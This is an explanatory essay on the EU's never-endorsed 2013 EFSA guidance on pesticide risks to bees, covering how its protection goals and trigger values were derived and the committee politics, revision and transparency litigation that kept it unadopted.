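# The EU's unadopted 2013 guidance on pesticide risks to bees, and what it implies for scientific advice on AI

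## How scientific advice on pesticides becomes binding in the EU

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is the EU agency that assesses risks in the food chain, including those of pesticides. In July 2013 it published a guidance document on which tests and calculations to use when judging whether a pesticide harms honey bees, bumble bees or solitary bees. In EU practice, assessors start using such a document once representatives of the member states have endorsed it in the Standing Committee on Plants, Animals, Food and Feed, which the European Commission chairs. The committee never endorsed this one. In 2019 the Commission and the member states asked EFSA to revise it, and EFSA's *Bees and pesticides* (2023) gave endorsement in the Standing Committee as the next step for the revision. On 20 May 2026 the campaign group PAN Europe wrote that formal adoption was still pending. In October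 2026 its *More delay in EU's protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026) reported that the EU's meetings to regulate pesticides had been at a standstill for over a year. Bodies advising governments on AI also face the question of what happens to expert advice when the people who must act on it do not take it up.

### Why scientists assess and politicians decide

EU food law divides work on risks between two groups. Risk assessors (for pesticides, EFSA and the national scientific agencies) estimate how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Risk managers (the Commission and the member states) decide what to do about it.

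The EU adopted this division after the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. On 20 March 1996 the British government announced a link between BSE in cattle and a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people. *The Creation of the European Food Authority* (Lafond, 2001) describes how a European Parliament inquiry then criticised both the scientific committee that advised on veterinary questions and the committee of national officials that voted on them. The inquiry concluded that the system's opacity enabled "national and/or industrial interests to infiltrate the Community decision-making process". In 1997 the Commission responded by placing its scientific committees under its consumer protection department, selecting their members more strictly and publishing minority opinions.

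Three years later the European Commission (2000) went further and proposed, in its White Paper on Food Safety, an independent authority that would assess and communicate risks but have no power to regulate. It argued that giving such a body regulatory power could bring an "unwarranted dilution of democratic accountability". The Commission also wanted to keep regulation and inspection together, and a regulatory authority would have required a change to the EU treaties. The Irish Times' *EU hopes safety body will clean up food industry* quotes David Byrne, the commissioner responsible, as saying "you must separate assessment from management, scientists from politicians".

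The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), which founded EFSA, separates risk assessment from risk management. Article 3 defines risk assessment as a scientific process of four steps: identifying a hazard, characterising it, estimating exposure to it and characterising the resulting risk. Risk management is a process "distinct from risk assessment", in which policymakers weigh the options, consult interested parties and consider the assessment together with "other legitimate factors". Article 6 requires risk managers to take EFSA's opinions into account, but not to follow them. Article 23 tasks EFSA with promoting and coordinating "uniform risk assessment methodologies", and EFSA produces guidance documents as part of that work. None of the twelve tasks listed in the article lets EFSA oblige anyone to use them.

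When ministers discussed the plan in March 2000, eight member states spoke for a sharp separation, and only Luxembourg doubted that it was always practicable. Lafond shared that doubt and called the exercise "somewhat artificial". His best example comes from fisheries. When scientists set a "safe" level for a fish stock, they have already chosen how much risk of collapse to accept. The ministers who later set catch limits inherit that choice, perhaps without understanding the criteria behind it. A method for assessing pesticides involves similar choices, because somebody has to decide how large a loss of bees is too large.

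### One substance, from dossier to field

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) sets out how a pesticide reaches the market. The EU approves the active substance, the ingredient that gives a pesticide its effect, and each member state then authorises the finished products that contain it.

The producer first sends a dossier to one member state, called the rapporteur, which the producer may propose. The producer bears the burden of proof. The dossier must contain a study, or a justification for omitting one, for every item in the data requirements (the EU regulations that list what an applicant must submit). It must also include the peer-reviewed literature from the previous ten years and cover at least one representative use of at least one product.

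The rapporteur has twelve months to write a draft assessment report, and up to six more if it needs further studies. EFSA then runs a peer review, in which it sends the draft to the applicant and the other member states, takes comments for 60 days and convenes experts if needed. Within another 120 days, or 150 with an expert consultation, it adopts a conclusion on whether the substance can be expected to meet the approval criteria. Article 12 requires EFSA to reach that conclusion "using guidance documents available at the time of application".

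Risk assessment ends with EFSA's conclusion, and risk management begins. The Commission then has six months to put a draft regulation before the Standing Committee that approves the substance, refuses it or changes the conditions of its use. The Commission must take EFSA's conclusion into account, but it may also weigh other legitimate factors and the precautionary principle. If everyone used the full time and nobody asked for more data or convened experts, about twenty-five months would pass between an admissible dossier and the Commission's draft. A first approval lasts up to ten years and a renewal, in most cases, up to fifteen. The 2009 regulation sets these limits, but they may soon change. PAN Europe's *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026) reported in September that member states had endorsed the Food and Feed Safety Omnibus, an amending package that would extend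 approval periods.

After a substance is approved, the company must still apply for authorisation of each product in every member state where it wants to sell it. The EU is divided into three zones (north, centre and south), and one state examines the application on behalf of its zone. That state applies the uniform principles, the EU's criteria for evaluating products, and, as in the approval of the substance, must use the guidance documents "available at the time of application". The other states in the zone then have 120 days to decide. One of them may refuse the product if local conditions leave an unacceptable risk that it cannot control by other means. A guidance document in general use therefore affects both the EU-wide decision on the substance and the decisions on each product.

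### The legal test for bees

For bees, the approval criterion stands in point 3.8.3 of Annex II to Regulation 1107/2009. A risk assessment based on "Community or internationally agreed test guidelines" has to establish one of two things about the proposed use:

- it "will result in a negligible exposure of honeybees"; or
- it has "no unacceptable acute or chronic effects on colony survival and development", a judgement that must also cover harm to larvae and changes in the bees' behaviour.

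An insecticide that farmers spray on a flowering crop is unlikely to pass on the first ground, so most of the argument concerns the second. The legislators set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" effects. Suppose a field study finds that colonies beside treated fields are 8 per cent smaller than colonies elsewhere. An assessor could not determine from point 3.8.3 whether that is a pass or a failure, how long the study should have run, or how many colonies it needed for a reliable figure. The point also covers only honeybees. Bumble bees and solitary bees come under Article 4, which rules out "unacceptable effects on the environment", including effects on non-target species, and is no more precise.

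Guidance documents fill this gap. Test guidelines describe how to run a given experiment, while guidance documents set out which experiments the assessor should ask for, in what order, and what results are acceptable. EFSA's 2013 guidance did this for bees, in far more detail than the scheme then in use. Such documents are technical and formally non-binding, but they can in effect determine which substances pass the assessment.

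### What force guidance has before endorsement

EFSA's web page *Pesticides and bees* states that assessors need the member states' endorsement before they can apply the guidance to the approval or renewal of active substances. The law is less clear. Articles 12 and 36 refer to "available" guidance without defining the word or mentioning endorsement, and a text on EFSA's website is available in the ordinary sense. Article 4 makes some environmental considerations, including the impact on non-target species, depend on whether there are "scientific methods accepted by the Authority", which is EFSA, not the committee. However, under Annex II, EFSA and the member states must take into consideration further guidance "developed in the framework of the Standing Committee", which suggests that a document gets its status from the committee's involvement.

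Assessors also have a general duty to judge "in the light of current scientific and technical knowledge", including knowledge that is not in the endorsed texts. The Advocate General's opinion in *Case C‑308/22*, a dispute between PAN Europe and the Dutch authorisation board before the Court of Justice of the European Union, dealt with the obligation to take account of current science "even outside of guidance documents". A national agency would therefore have some legal basis for drawing on an unendorsed method.

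Using a newer method before it is endorsed is difficult in practice because companies plan their studies years ahead, to fit the guidance they expect to apply when they file. If no endorsed guidance requires a long feeding study or a test on bumble bees, the dossier may well contain neither, and an assessor who uses the newer method would lack the data for it. If the substance were refused for that reason, the applicant could object that nobody had told it to produce the data. Member states in the same zone also rely on one another's assessments, which works badly if each picks its own method. Endorsement addresses these problems by setting a date from which everyone knows what to submit.

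### Who can adopt guidance, and by what majority

The Standing Committee works under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), which provides two main procedures. Approving or refusing an active substance falls under the examination procedure, which requires a qualified majority. Since November 2014, the EU treaty has defined a qualified majority as at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of the present 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four or more states that together have more than 35 per cent of the population can therefore block a majority. In 2013, when EFSA published its guidance, each state's vote still had a fixed weight.

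If there is no qualified majority for or against a draft, the committee has delivered "no opinion", and for pesticide approvals this means the Commission cannot yet adopt the draft. It can amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee, where the member states vote again. If the appeal committee also delivers no opinion, the Commission may adopt the measure.

The advisory procedure constrains the Commission much less. If the committee votes, it does so by simple majority. The Commission then makes its own decision, "taking the utmost account" of the committee's discussions and opinion.

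| Result in the committee | Examination procedure (approving a substance) | Advisory procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in favour | Commission must adopt | Commission decides |
| No majority either way | Commission must amend the draft or appeal | Commission decides |
| Majority against | Commission must amend, appeal or give up | Commission decides, taking "utmost account" of the opinion |

Article 77 of Regulation 1107/2009 allows the Commission to adopt "technical and other guidance documents" under the advisory procedure, and to ask EFSA to prepare them. According to the preamble, this procedure applies because such guidelines are not binding. As the regulation is written, the Commission could therefore have adopted the 2013 bee guidance without a qualified majority, even if most member states opposed it.

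Article 77 gives only illustrative examples of the guidance it covers, and it makes no exception for guidance that is controversial or costly to industry. One can still argue that it does not cover a document that settles how much harm to bees is acceptable. Its examples are modest, such as explanatory notes and advice on applications for micro-organisms and pheromones, and a document of that kind may look more like legislation. The Commission can instead amend the data requirements or the uniform principles themselves, but this requires an older procedure that also gives the European Parliament and the Council of ministers the power to block the change.

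The need for broad agreement was therefore partly custom. The European Commission's list of pesticide guidance marks at least one document as "Noted by SCoPAFF" (the committee's abbreviation), and noting a text is not a vote under either procedure. The custom has some support in law, because the chair must look for solutions with "the widest possible support" in the committee. It also makes practical sense, because the states in the committee also act as rapporteurs and authorise products. If their agencies reject a method, it is unlikely to see much use, even if the Commission has adopted it.

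It is harder to establish how broad the agreement had to be. EFSA writes that the committee never endorsed the 2013 guidance "unanimously", but neither procedure requires unanimity, which would give each state a veto. According to other accounts, a majority of member states opposed the text. If EFSA's description is right, a handful of governments could have held up a method that most accepted, whereas if a majority was opposed, the Commission would have had to overrule most of the committee. For years, outsiders could not check which account was more accurate. According to the European Ombudsman, when a complainant asked in 2018 for the papers of the committee's discussions, the Commission withheld 27 of the 29 documents it had identified, saying they contained the positions of individual member states.

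## What the 2013 guidance required and why it was disputed

### The 2002 scheme and its gaps

EFSA wrote its guidance to replace a scheme the Commission had published in 2002, which relied on laboratory tests with adult worker honey bees. These tests measured the LD50, the dose that kills half the bees, for a substance on the bee's body and in its food. Assessors divided the amount a farmer would apply, in grams per hectare, by the LD50, in micrograms per bee, to get the hazard quotient. A hazard quotient of 50 or less counted as an acceptable risk.

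Members of the European Parliament and beekeepers' associations told the Commission they doubted this kind of assessment was adequate. The Commission asked EFSA to examine the science and then write new guidance. EFSA's pesticides panel published its opinion in May 2012, and EFSA (2013) built on it. The old tests did not show how small daily doses of a pesticide affect adult bees. Assessors considered larvae only for substances that disrupt insect growth, and they had no scheme for bumble bees or solitary bees.

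The panel also found it difficult to relate the threshold of 50 to any particular level of harm. As the July 2014 reissue of EFSA (2013) notes, the "acceptable" risk below 50 had no definition in terms of dead or impaired bees. (The reissue rearranged the text and added calculators, but left the substance as it was.)

### How the 2013 method worked

Under the new method, assessors had to consider contact with spray or dust, residues in nectar and pollen, and contaminated water, including puddles and the droplets that some plants exude from their leaves. They also had to consider bees feeding on the treated crop, weeds in the field, plants in the field margin, neighbouring crops and the next year's crop.

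The applicant had to supply single-dose tests by contact and by mouth, a ten-day feeding test on adults and a test on larvae. The feeding test included a check on the hypopharyngeal glands, which nurse bees use to make food for larvae. The applicant also had to supply a test of whether the substance's effects build up over time.

Assessment proceeded in tiers, starting with a quick screening step that used worst-case assumptions. A substance that failed screening went to the first tier, where the assessor repeated the calculation for each place a bee might feed. If it failed again, the applicant could measure actual residues, accept restrictions on use or run studies in tunnels and fields.

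For contact, the guidance kept the hazard quotient. For food, it used an exposure–toxicity ratio (ETR):

ETR = application rate (kg per hectare) × shortcut value ÷ toxic dose (µg per bee)

The shortcut value is the amount of substance, in micrograms, that a bee would take in each day if the farmer applied one kilogram per hectare. For adult honey bees and a downward spray it is 7.6. Larvae have their own shortcut values, and their toxic dose is the highest one that causes no effect. A substance fails if its result exceeds the trigger value:

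| Test | Honey bees | Bumble bees | Solitary bees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, downward spray (hazard quotient) | 42 | 7 | 8 |
| Contact, sideways or upward spray (hazard quotient) | 85 | 14 | 16 |
| Single oral dose (ETR) | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.04 |
| Ten-day feeding (ETR) | 0.03 | 0.0048 | 0.0054 |
| Larvae (ETR) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gland development (ETR) | 1 | – | – |

For dust from treated seed, EFSA divided the contact trigger by three, which gives 14 for honey bees.

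A hypothetical insecticide that farmers spray downwards at 90 grams per hectare, with a contact LD50 of 2 µg per bee, has a hazard quotient of 90 ÷ 2 = 45. It passes the old threshold of 50 but fails the new one of 42. In orchards, where sprayers point sideways and each bee picks up less, the new threshold is 85, so the insecticide would pass.

Suppose 1 µg a day in food kills half the bees within ten days. At 0.09 kg per hectare, a bee takes in 0.09 × 7.6 = 0.68 µg a day, so the ETR is 0.68, about 23 times the trigger of 0.03. In the first tier, the assessor may multiply the ETR by 0.72, because residues break down, and replace the shortcut value with one for the particular crop. If the crop's value were also 7.6, the ETR would fall to 0.49 and the product would still fail by a wide margin. The ten-day test therefore mattered far more than the change from 50 to 42.

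### From 7 per cent to a trigger value

The trigger values follow from a specific protection goal, a statement of what to protect and how much harm to accept. EFSA's working group used expert judgement to sort losses in colony size into four classes: negligible (3.5 to 7 per cent), small (7 to 15), medium (15 to 35) and large (above 35). The group agreed that a colony losing more than a third of its bees would probably be in trouble. It defined "negligible" partly on biological grounds and partly by what an experiment could detect, and set the classes in between arbitrarily. The Standing Committee then chose negligible effects as the goal, so a pesticide could reduce a colony's size by at most 7 per cent.

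EFSA used a published mathematical model of a bee colony to work out how many extra deaths this allowed. In the model, a colony shrinks by 7 per cent if its foragers, the workers that collect food, die at three times the normal rate for two days, twice the normal rate for three days or one and a half times the normal rate for six. Single-dose tests last two days, so EFSA used the tripled rate. It derived normal death rates from seven studies, ranging from 5.3 to 20.8 per cent of foragers a day, and used the lowest. Tripling 5.3 per cent adds 10.6 percentage points, which became the acceptable extra mortality.

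The invented insecticide shows how EFSA turned the 10.6 per cent limit into a trigger value for the hazard quotient. Ninety grams per hectare is 0.9 µg per square centimetre, and a square centimetre is roughly the area of one side of a bee. EFSA assumed that foragers pick up between 0 and 0.9 µg, 0.45 µg on average, and that deaths rise in a straight line to 50 per cent at the LD50. With an LD50 of 2 µg, the average dose kills 11.25 per cent of foragers, slightly above the limit. On these assumptions, predicted mortality is always a quarter of the hazard quotient, so the trigger is 4 × 10.6 = 42.4, which EFSA rounded to 42.

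The trigger depends heavily on the choice of 5.3 per cent. If EFSA had used the median of the studies, 13 per cent, the same calculation would have given 104, and the invented product would have passed easily. EFSA defended using the lowest figure as a precaution, given how few studies there were. This is reasonable, but how cautious to be when data are scarce is also a question for risk managers.

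The ten-day trigger adds further caution, because it is considerably stricter than the 7 per cent goal alone would require. Over ten days the model allows forager deaths to rise by a factor of 1.27, which adds 1.43 percentage points a day to the normal 5.3 per cent. EFSA set the trigger at the dose that would kill 1.43 per cent of bees in the feeding test, but the test counts deaths over all ten days, while 1.43 per cent is a daily allowance.

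No experiment could have shown that 7 per cent was the right limit, because the law does not define "unacceptable" effects. The European Commission's *Workshop on EFSA Guidance Document on the Risk Assessment of Plant Protection* (2014), a draft report on a meeting of 45 national experts in December 2013, states that risk managers decided the goal in 2012, when EFSA consulted them on its draft. But at the meeting many member states wanted to revisit the 7 per cent, and some wanted risk managers to choose the background mortality from several options. They also asked for an evaluation of the thresholds' practical effects. The committee had agreed to "negligible" effects, a class whose limits the experts had set, before anyone had established the practical consequences. Once the figure was in a technical document of more than 260 pages, it was easy to mistake it for a scientific finding.

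### How many products would fail

The European Crop Protection Association (ECPA), the pesticide manufacturers' trade body, estimated that 77 per cent of all substances would fail the first tier for honey bees alone. A simple first test saves little work if most substances fail it. ECPA's *Bee Pollinator Risk Assessment* (2017) argues that the triggers were too cautious to separate insecticides from products that do not target insects.

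The formulas give this objection some support. In the screening step, a herbicide applied at one kilogram per hectare exposes a honey bee to 7.6 µg a day. To pass, its ten-day lethal dose would have to be at least 253 µg per bee per day. By comparison, participants at the December 2013 meeting discussed substances with an LD50 above 100 µg per bee as ones that could be considered non-toxic to bees. A herbicide can therefore fail mainly because farmers use a lot of it.

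EFSA's answer is that a product that fails the first tier is reassessed with better data or restrictions on use, and should be refused only if it still looks harmful after that. EFSA also listed the assumptions that made its method more or less cautious. The more cautious ones were that hives stood at the edge of the treated field and that nectar contained little sugar, so bees had to drink more of it. The method was less cautious in that it tested healthy colonies, left out residues in wax and ignored exposure to several pesticides at once. ECPA's description of the method as "extremely conservative" fits the exposure estimates better than the scheme as a whole.

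Later evidence also weakens the claim that the first tier could not distinguish between products, at least for larvae. *Improving pesticide regulation by use of impact analyses* reports a second analysis using new chronic-toxicity data from ECPA's member companies. For larvae, *Evaluation of honey bee larvae data* found that EFSA's first tier clearly separated insecticides from herbicides and fungicides. ECPA's proposed alternatives raised the pass rates slightly or not at all.

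### The size of the field trials

A product that fails the lower tiers may need a field trial, and the 7 per cent goal determines how large that trial must be. Colonies differ in size for many reasons, including weather and disease, so a small difference between treated and untreated colonies can arise by chance. EFSA wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 7 per cent loss. It calculated that a trial with seven colonies per field would need 14 pairs of fields, or 196 colonies across 28 fields, assuming that colony sizes vary by 15 per cent within fields and by 5 per cent between them.

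ECPA objected that a single study would need 448 square kilometres, more than the area of Malta. The figure matches 28 fields, each in its own square with four-kilometre sides, the distance EFSA recommended between treated and untreated colonies. The fields themselves could total as little as 56 hectares, and the rest of the land would only keep the bees apart. Even so, it would be very hard to find 28 suitable sites with no other crop attractive to bees within two kilometres. *Neonicotinoids and bee health* (Campbell, 2013) raised the same problem with the draft guidance and warned that assessors would reject field studies and rely on less realistic tunnel tests.

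ECPA also argued that colonies naturally fluctuate by much more than 7 per cent, making it practically impossible to rule out a pesticide effect of that size. This overstates the problem, because a trial compares averages across many colonies, and natural fluctuations affect both the treated and control groups. A smaller trial would be cheaper but would miss smaller losses. By EFSA's formula, a trial with three pairs of fields would reliably detect only losses of about 14 per cent or more, twice the permitted level. EFSA suggested that applicants could use fewer fields if they measured more precisely or controlled other causes of variation. But the trial size followed from the goal, so much smaller trials would have required a looser goal or less certainty.

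The goal itself was weakly justified, however. *Design and analysis of field studies with bees*, a critical review of the draft, concluded that EFSA had set its criteria for negligible effects without convincing scientific argument. EFSA's own account of how it drew the classes partly supports this criticism, because EFSA set some of the boundaries arbitrarily.

### Bees without validated tests

No validated laboratory tests existed for bumble bees or solitary bees in 2013. EFSA proposed single-dose test protocols adapted from those for honey bees. For chronic and larval toxicity, it told assessors to use honey bee results and divide the toxic dose by ten. It based this factor on a comparison of 18 bee species, in which sensitivity differed by less than a factor of ten in about 95 per cent of 145 cases.

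This factor of ten and the lower triggers together made the screening step almost impossible to pass. Suppose half of a group of honey bees survive 100 µg of a substance every day for ten days. Dividing by ten gives an assumed lethal dose of 10 µg for bumble bees. With the bumble bee shortcut value of 11.2, the substance would fail at any application rate above about 4 grams per hectare. The European Commission reported that when national experts tried the scheme on case studies in December 2013, the assessments for bumble bees and solitary bees failed the screening step, and the experts had no data to refine the result. They found that the scheme worked well for honey bees, and an assessment with EFSA's calculator took about 15 minutes once the data were available.

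Some honey bee tests were also unfinished. The ten-day and larval tests relied on draft methods, and the gland test had no draft guideline. Several experts doubted that gland development was the best measure of harm short of death. Others replied that some data were better than none, and that without these tests the assessment would not cover chronic effects or harm to larvae. Unvalidated tests can give unreliable results, but leaving them out treats an unmeasured risk as zero. The experts suggested bringing in each test as it became ready, which would have let the honey bee scheme start first.

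### What the 2023 revision changed

When the Commission asked for a revision in 2019, it told EFSA to review the evidence on background mortality, the field-study requirements and the protection goals. In June 2020 EFSA offered risk managers four ways to set the goal:

- by the loss a colony can suffer and still survive in the long term;
- by how much colony sizes vary naturally;
- by choosing an acceptable percentage loss in advance;
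- by the acceptable reduction in services such as pollination.

A majority preferred the approach based on natural variation, according to *EFSA is working to protect bees and shape the future of environmental risk assessment* (More, Auteri and colleagues, 2021). EFSA simulated colonies without pesticides in nineteen European settings to see how much their sizes varied. The idea was that an effect within this range would keep pollination within its normal range too. This gives the limit a firmer basis than the classes of 2013, but how much of the range a pesticide may use up is still a value judgement. If every colony shrinks by a tenth, the average falls by a tenth, even if each colony remains within the normal range.

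In June 2021 ministers set the limit for honey bees at 10 per cent. PAN Europe's *A new guidance document to better protect bees against pesticides* criticised the decision as too lenient. Under the 2013 formula and the same assumptions, a field trial would need about 7 pairs of fields to detect a 10 per cent loss, half as many as for a 7 per cent loss. Critics of the 7 per cent figure could therefore claim some success, but ministers kept the principle that a pesticide may cause only a small loss in colonies at the edge of a treated field.

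The data did not allow a similar decision for bumble bees and solitary bees. EFSA (2022) could use only the untreated groups in a few field experiments, and most risk managers chose an "undefined threshold". *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (Adriaanse, Arce and colleagues, 2023) reports that risk managers also broadly agreed to require higher-tier studies of these bees more often, so that a later decision could use better data. Industry had been right that little was known about these species, but ECPA's proposal to let honey bees represent them was not accepted.

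The 2023 method distinguishes four cases: contact, a single dose in food, repeated doses in food, and larvae. Assessors now use the steepness of a substance's dose–response curve, whereas the 2013 triggers were based on a straight line. EFSA dropped exposure through water because it could not reliably estimate how much water bees drink or how often they collect it. In 2013, national experts had already found the puddle calculation hard to apply. The revision also added colony feeding studies, which ECPA had requested, to the higher tiers.

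The revised guidance kept the chronic and larval assessments, whose absence had been among the main gaps in the 2002 scheme, and kept field trials as the highest tier. ECPA's estimate of 77 per cent applied to the old triggers, so it cannot simply be carried over to the new method. Adriaanse and colleagues still lacked the data to assess bees' exposure through nesting in contaminated soil, a route EFSA's panel had identified in 2012.

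## How the guidance stayed unadopted, and what it did meanwhile

### Five years without a decision

After EFSA published the guidance in July 2013, the Commission could ask the Standing Committee to endorse it or, under the advisory procedure, adopt it against the committee's advice. The Commission sought agreement, first at the Dutch-led workshop of national experts in December 2013. The committee discussed the guidance in July 2014, the month EFSA reissued it, but did not endorse it.

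According to the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, whose complaint Agence Europe reported, the Commission initially proposed to validate the guidance through an implementing decision. It also proposed phasing the guidance in, much as the workshop's experts had suggested, but the member states rejected that plan in October 2018.

By then one of the technical objections, that the tests were unfinished, was much weaker. In October 2017 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose test guidelines regulators in most industrial countries accept, adopted guidelines for the ten-day honey bee test and for single-dose tests on bumble bees, which had not been ready in 2013. Solitary bees still had no validated test, and the disputes over trigger values and field trials remained. But a government that objected only to unfinished tests could have accepted a first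 phase in 2018.

The Commission could still have used the advisory procedure, but in March 2019 it asked EFSA to revise the guidance instead. This sent the decision from the risk managers back to the risk assessor, although much of the disagreement was about how much harm to accept.

### The vote of July 2019 and Parliament's objection

While EFSA worked on the revision, the Commission also tried to bring a small part of the method into force. It drafted an amendment to the uniform principles that covered only the acute toxicity of pesticides to honey bees, and the committee approved it by qualified majority in July 2019. A Commission spokeswoman told Agence Europe that the amendment would let member states implement part of the guidance. According to EUbusiness, the scope was narrow because most member states opposed the full provisions, which forced the Commission to compromise.

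The compromise left out the ten-day feeding test, the part of the method most likely to change a result, and did nothing for bumble bees or solitary bees. Greens/EFA's *Protection of bees against harmful pesticides* called the compromise the latest of many "black box" scandals in the committee system and urged Parliament to stop it.

Parliament could block the amendment if a majority of all its members, at least 376, objected. On 23 October 2019 it did so by 533 votes to 67, with 100 abstentions. In the resolution, Parliament called it "unacceptable" that member states opposed the full guidance.

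Parliament could block the Commission's draft but not replace it, so its objection did not bring the full guidance any closer to adoption. Assessors kept using the 2002 scheme, including its acute thresholds. Bees probably lost little, because the acute part alone would have changed few outcomes. But the vote left the revision of the guidance as the only political route still open.

### From the revision to the next set of amendments

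Risk managers took a year to settle the new protection goal. At a meeting on 30 June 2020, fifteen countries backed the approach based on natural variation, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *EU environmental groups say proposed pesticide rules would ‘water down’ protection* (2020). An informal vote in mid-July gave a similar result. Ministers set the limit for honey bees in June 2021, and EFSA published the revised guidance in May 2023.

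The Commission then took the view that the law had to change first. In a presentation on 12 May 2026, *Regulation 1107/2009*, a Commission official, Williams (2026), stated that the committee could endorse the bee guidance once the EU had amended the data requirements and the uniform principles. The legal reason for this order is that the uniform principles contain the old hazard quotient of 50, so a new method with other thresholds would fit poorly with them.

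The amendments have moved slowly. A public consultation on them ended on 9 October 2025. Late that year, the Commission was "finalising" them, according to minutes from EFSA (2025), and Williams announced that member states would see new final texts in May 2026. The committee might vote in June, after which Parliament and the Council would have three months to object. PAN Europe complained that same month that the Commission had first planned the vote for 2025 and kept postponing it.

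The June vote appears not to have happened. PAN Europe's *EU Standing Committee on Plants, Animals, Food and Feed (SCoPAFF)* (2026), a letter sent before the meeting of 29 and 30 June, commented on fourteen agenda items but not on the amendments, although the group had asked for a vote on them five weeks earlier. In October PAN Europe reported that the committee had banned one substance, buprofezin, at its September meeting, after more than a year of standstill. Neither text rules out a vote on the amendments later in the year, but there is no sign that the committee has endorsed the bee guidance.

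Even if the committee approved the amendments as early as January 2027 and nobody objected, scrutiny would not end until April 2027. If the two-year transition that Williams mentioned ran from then, applicants would have to meet the new requirements from April 2029. It takes about twenty-five months to get from an admissible dossier to the Commission's draft decision, so the first decisions on substances that had to meet the requirements would come around May 2031, nearly eighteen years after EFSA published the original guidance.

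### Why birds and mammals went faster

EFSA also published revised guidance on birds and mammals in 2023, and it covers applications submitted since 1 October 2025. EFSA wrote the bee guidance too, and the same committee dealt with both documents, so general slowness in the system cannot explain the whole delay for bees.

The need to amend the law does not by itself explain why the bee guidance stayed unadopted. According to EFSA's minutes, the pending amendments reflected new guidance on birds and mammals as well as on bees, but the birds and mammals guidance came into use before the amendments were ready.

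The revised guidance on birds and mammals was easier to fit into the existing rules. For these animals, the uniform principles require the toxic dose to exceed the expected exposure by a factor of ten for acute effects and five for long-term effects, and the revised guidance uses those factors. It also replaced a 2009 EFSA guidance document that assessors already used. The bee guidance added species that had no assessment scheme and tests that the 2002 scheme did not require, and it used different thresholds.

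Member states also found ways to work around missing data. The new birds and mammals method calls for a benchmark dose, a statistical estimate of the dose that causes a set level of effect. Older dossiers often lack one, and Williams reports that national authorities agreed to use the older measure, the highest dose without an observed (adverse) effect, until the EU had derived a benchmark dose for the substance. For another disputed factor, one member state decides on behalf of the rest. Under a similar arrangement for bees, member states could have applied the honey bee tests first and left the other species for later, roughly as a phased plan would have done.

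A third file resembles the bee case more closely. In 2020 EFSA delivered new scenarios for estimating pesticide concentrations in surface water, based on twenty years of weather data. Risk managers only had to decide how severe a case to use, either the 80th percentile of the modelled conditions or the stricter 90th. By March 2026, almost six years later, they still had not decided. According to Williams, seven member states preferred the 80th, eleven preferred the 90th and three had no position. The pesticide industry had supplied an impact assessment, and the Commission was asking for the data behind it.

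Guidance seems to stall when it forces governments to state openly how much risk they accept, especially if the answer could take products off the market. Three cases are too few to prove this, but it explains them better than a general lack of capacity does.

### Lobbying, cost or lack of consensus

Campaign groups blame the pesticide industry. In *A new guidance document to better protect bees against pesticides*, Martin Dermine, who directs PAN Europe, attributed the member states' blockade to "a massive campaign from the agrilobby". Berardi (2025) used the bee guidance as a case study of how companies try to control what counts as "sound science" in risk assessment. Berardi is a contact person for PAN Europe, so the two accounts are not independent.

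The industry campaigned, and the 2019 mandate reopened several points that its trade body, ECPA, had attacked. But national experts had raised some of the same points in December 2013, before ECPA published its 2017 critique. Companies may have persuaded governments, or governments may have reached similar views through their own agencies. The overlap between ECPA's demands and the mandate does not show which. Berardi rightly hedges, writing that the opaque committee procedure "presumably" played an important role.

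Cost and feasibility explain more of the early resistance. A method that failed most substances at the first tier, then required field trials across 28 fields, would have burdened companies and the national agencies that check their work. This burden explains the states' reluctance to adopt everything at once better than it explains the refusal of a phased plan after the OECD had adopted the ten-day test. Companies were also not free to ignore such tests, because the EU's data requirements and uniform principles already covered chronic toxicity and effects on larvae, according to Simon Delso's *Bee Guidance Document Saga* (2025), a presentation for the beekeepers' association BeeLife. For honey bees, much of what was missing was an agreed way to judge the results.

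The Commission says the guidance was not adopted because member states did not agree. They did disagree, but this could block the guidance only because the Commission chose to wait for consensus instead of using the advisory procedure. The Commission had practical reasons for restraint, but its explanation leaves out this choice.

### The fight over member states' positions

These explanations would be easier to assess with a record of which governments objected, when and on what grounds, but the Commission kept that information confidential. The European Ombudsman recommended in 2019 that it release the documents showing the member states' positions, but the recommendation was not binding and the Commission refused.

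Pollinis, a French group that campaigns to protect pollinators, sued for access to the committee documents, and in September 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusals to release them. The court held that the confidentiality rules of such committees do not by themselves justify keeping individual states' positions secret, and that the Commission must show how disclosure would cause serious harm. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal (case C-726/22 P) in January 2025.

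Pollinis won its case too late to affect the 2013 guidance. When the General Court ruled, EFSA had been working on the revision for more than three years, and by the final judgment the revised text was over a year old. While the committee was deciding, a government could tell its voters that it cared about bees and oppose the guidance in Brussels, and nobody could check. The judgments make that harder to do with the 2023 text, although someone still has to request the documents and may have to wait for them.

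### The neonicotinoid ban

EFSA considers endorsement of the guidance necessary for approvals and renewals, but the Commission can also order a review of a substance at other times. The unadopted guidance had its largest effect in those reviews.

The Commission asked EFSA to review new evidence on imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam, three neonicotinoids (insecticides that spread throughout a plant, including its nectar and pollen). EFSA used the 2013 guidance, including its schemes for bumble bees and solitary bees. In February 2018 it concluded that most uses of the three substances posed a risk to bees. For every outdoor use, it found a high risk in at least one part of the assessment. On 27 April 2018, sixteen member states with about 76 per cent of the EU's population voted to ban all use outside permanent greenhouses.

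If most of the 28 member states opposed the full guidance, as EUbusiness reports, at least fifteen did. Sixteen had voted for a ban that rested on it. Unless governments changed their minds between the two decisions, at least three accepted the method's results for these insecticides but opposed it as a general rule. Those positions may be consistent, because the neonicotinoids had been studied unusually extensively, and a ban on three substances has a known cost, whereas a new method affects every future application.

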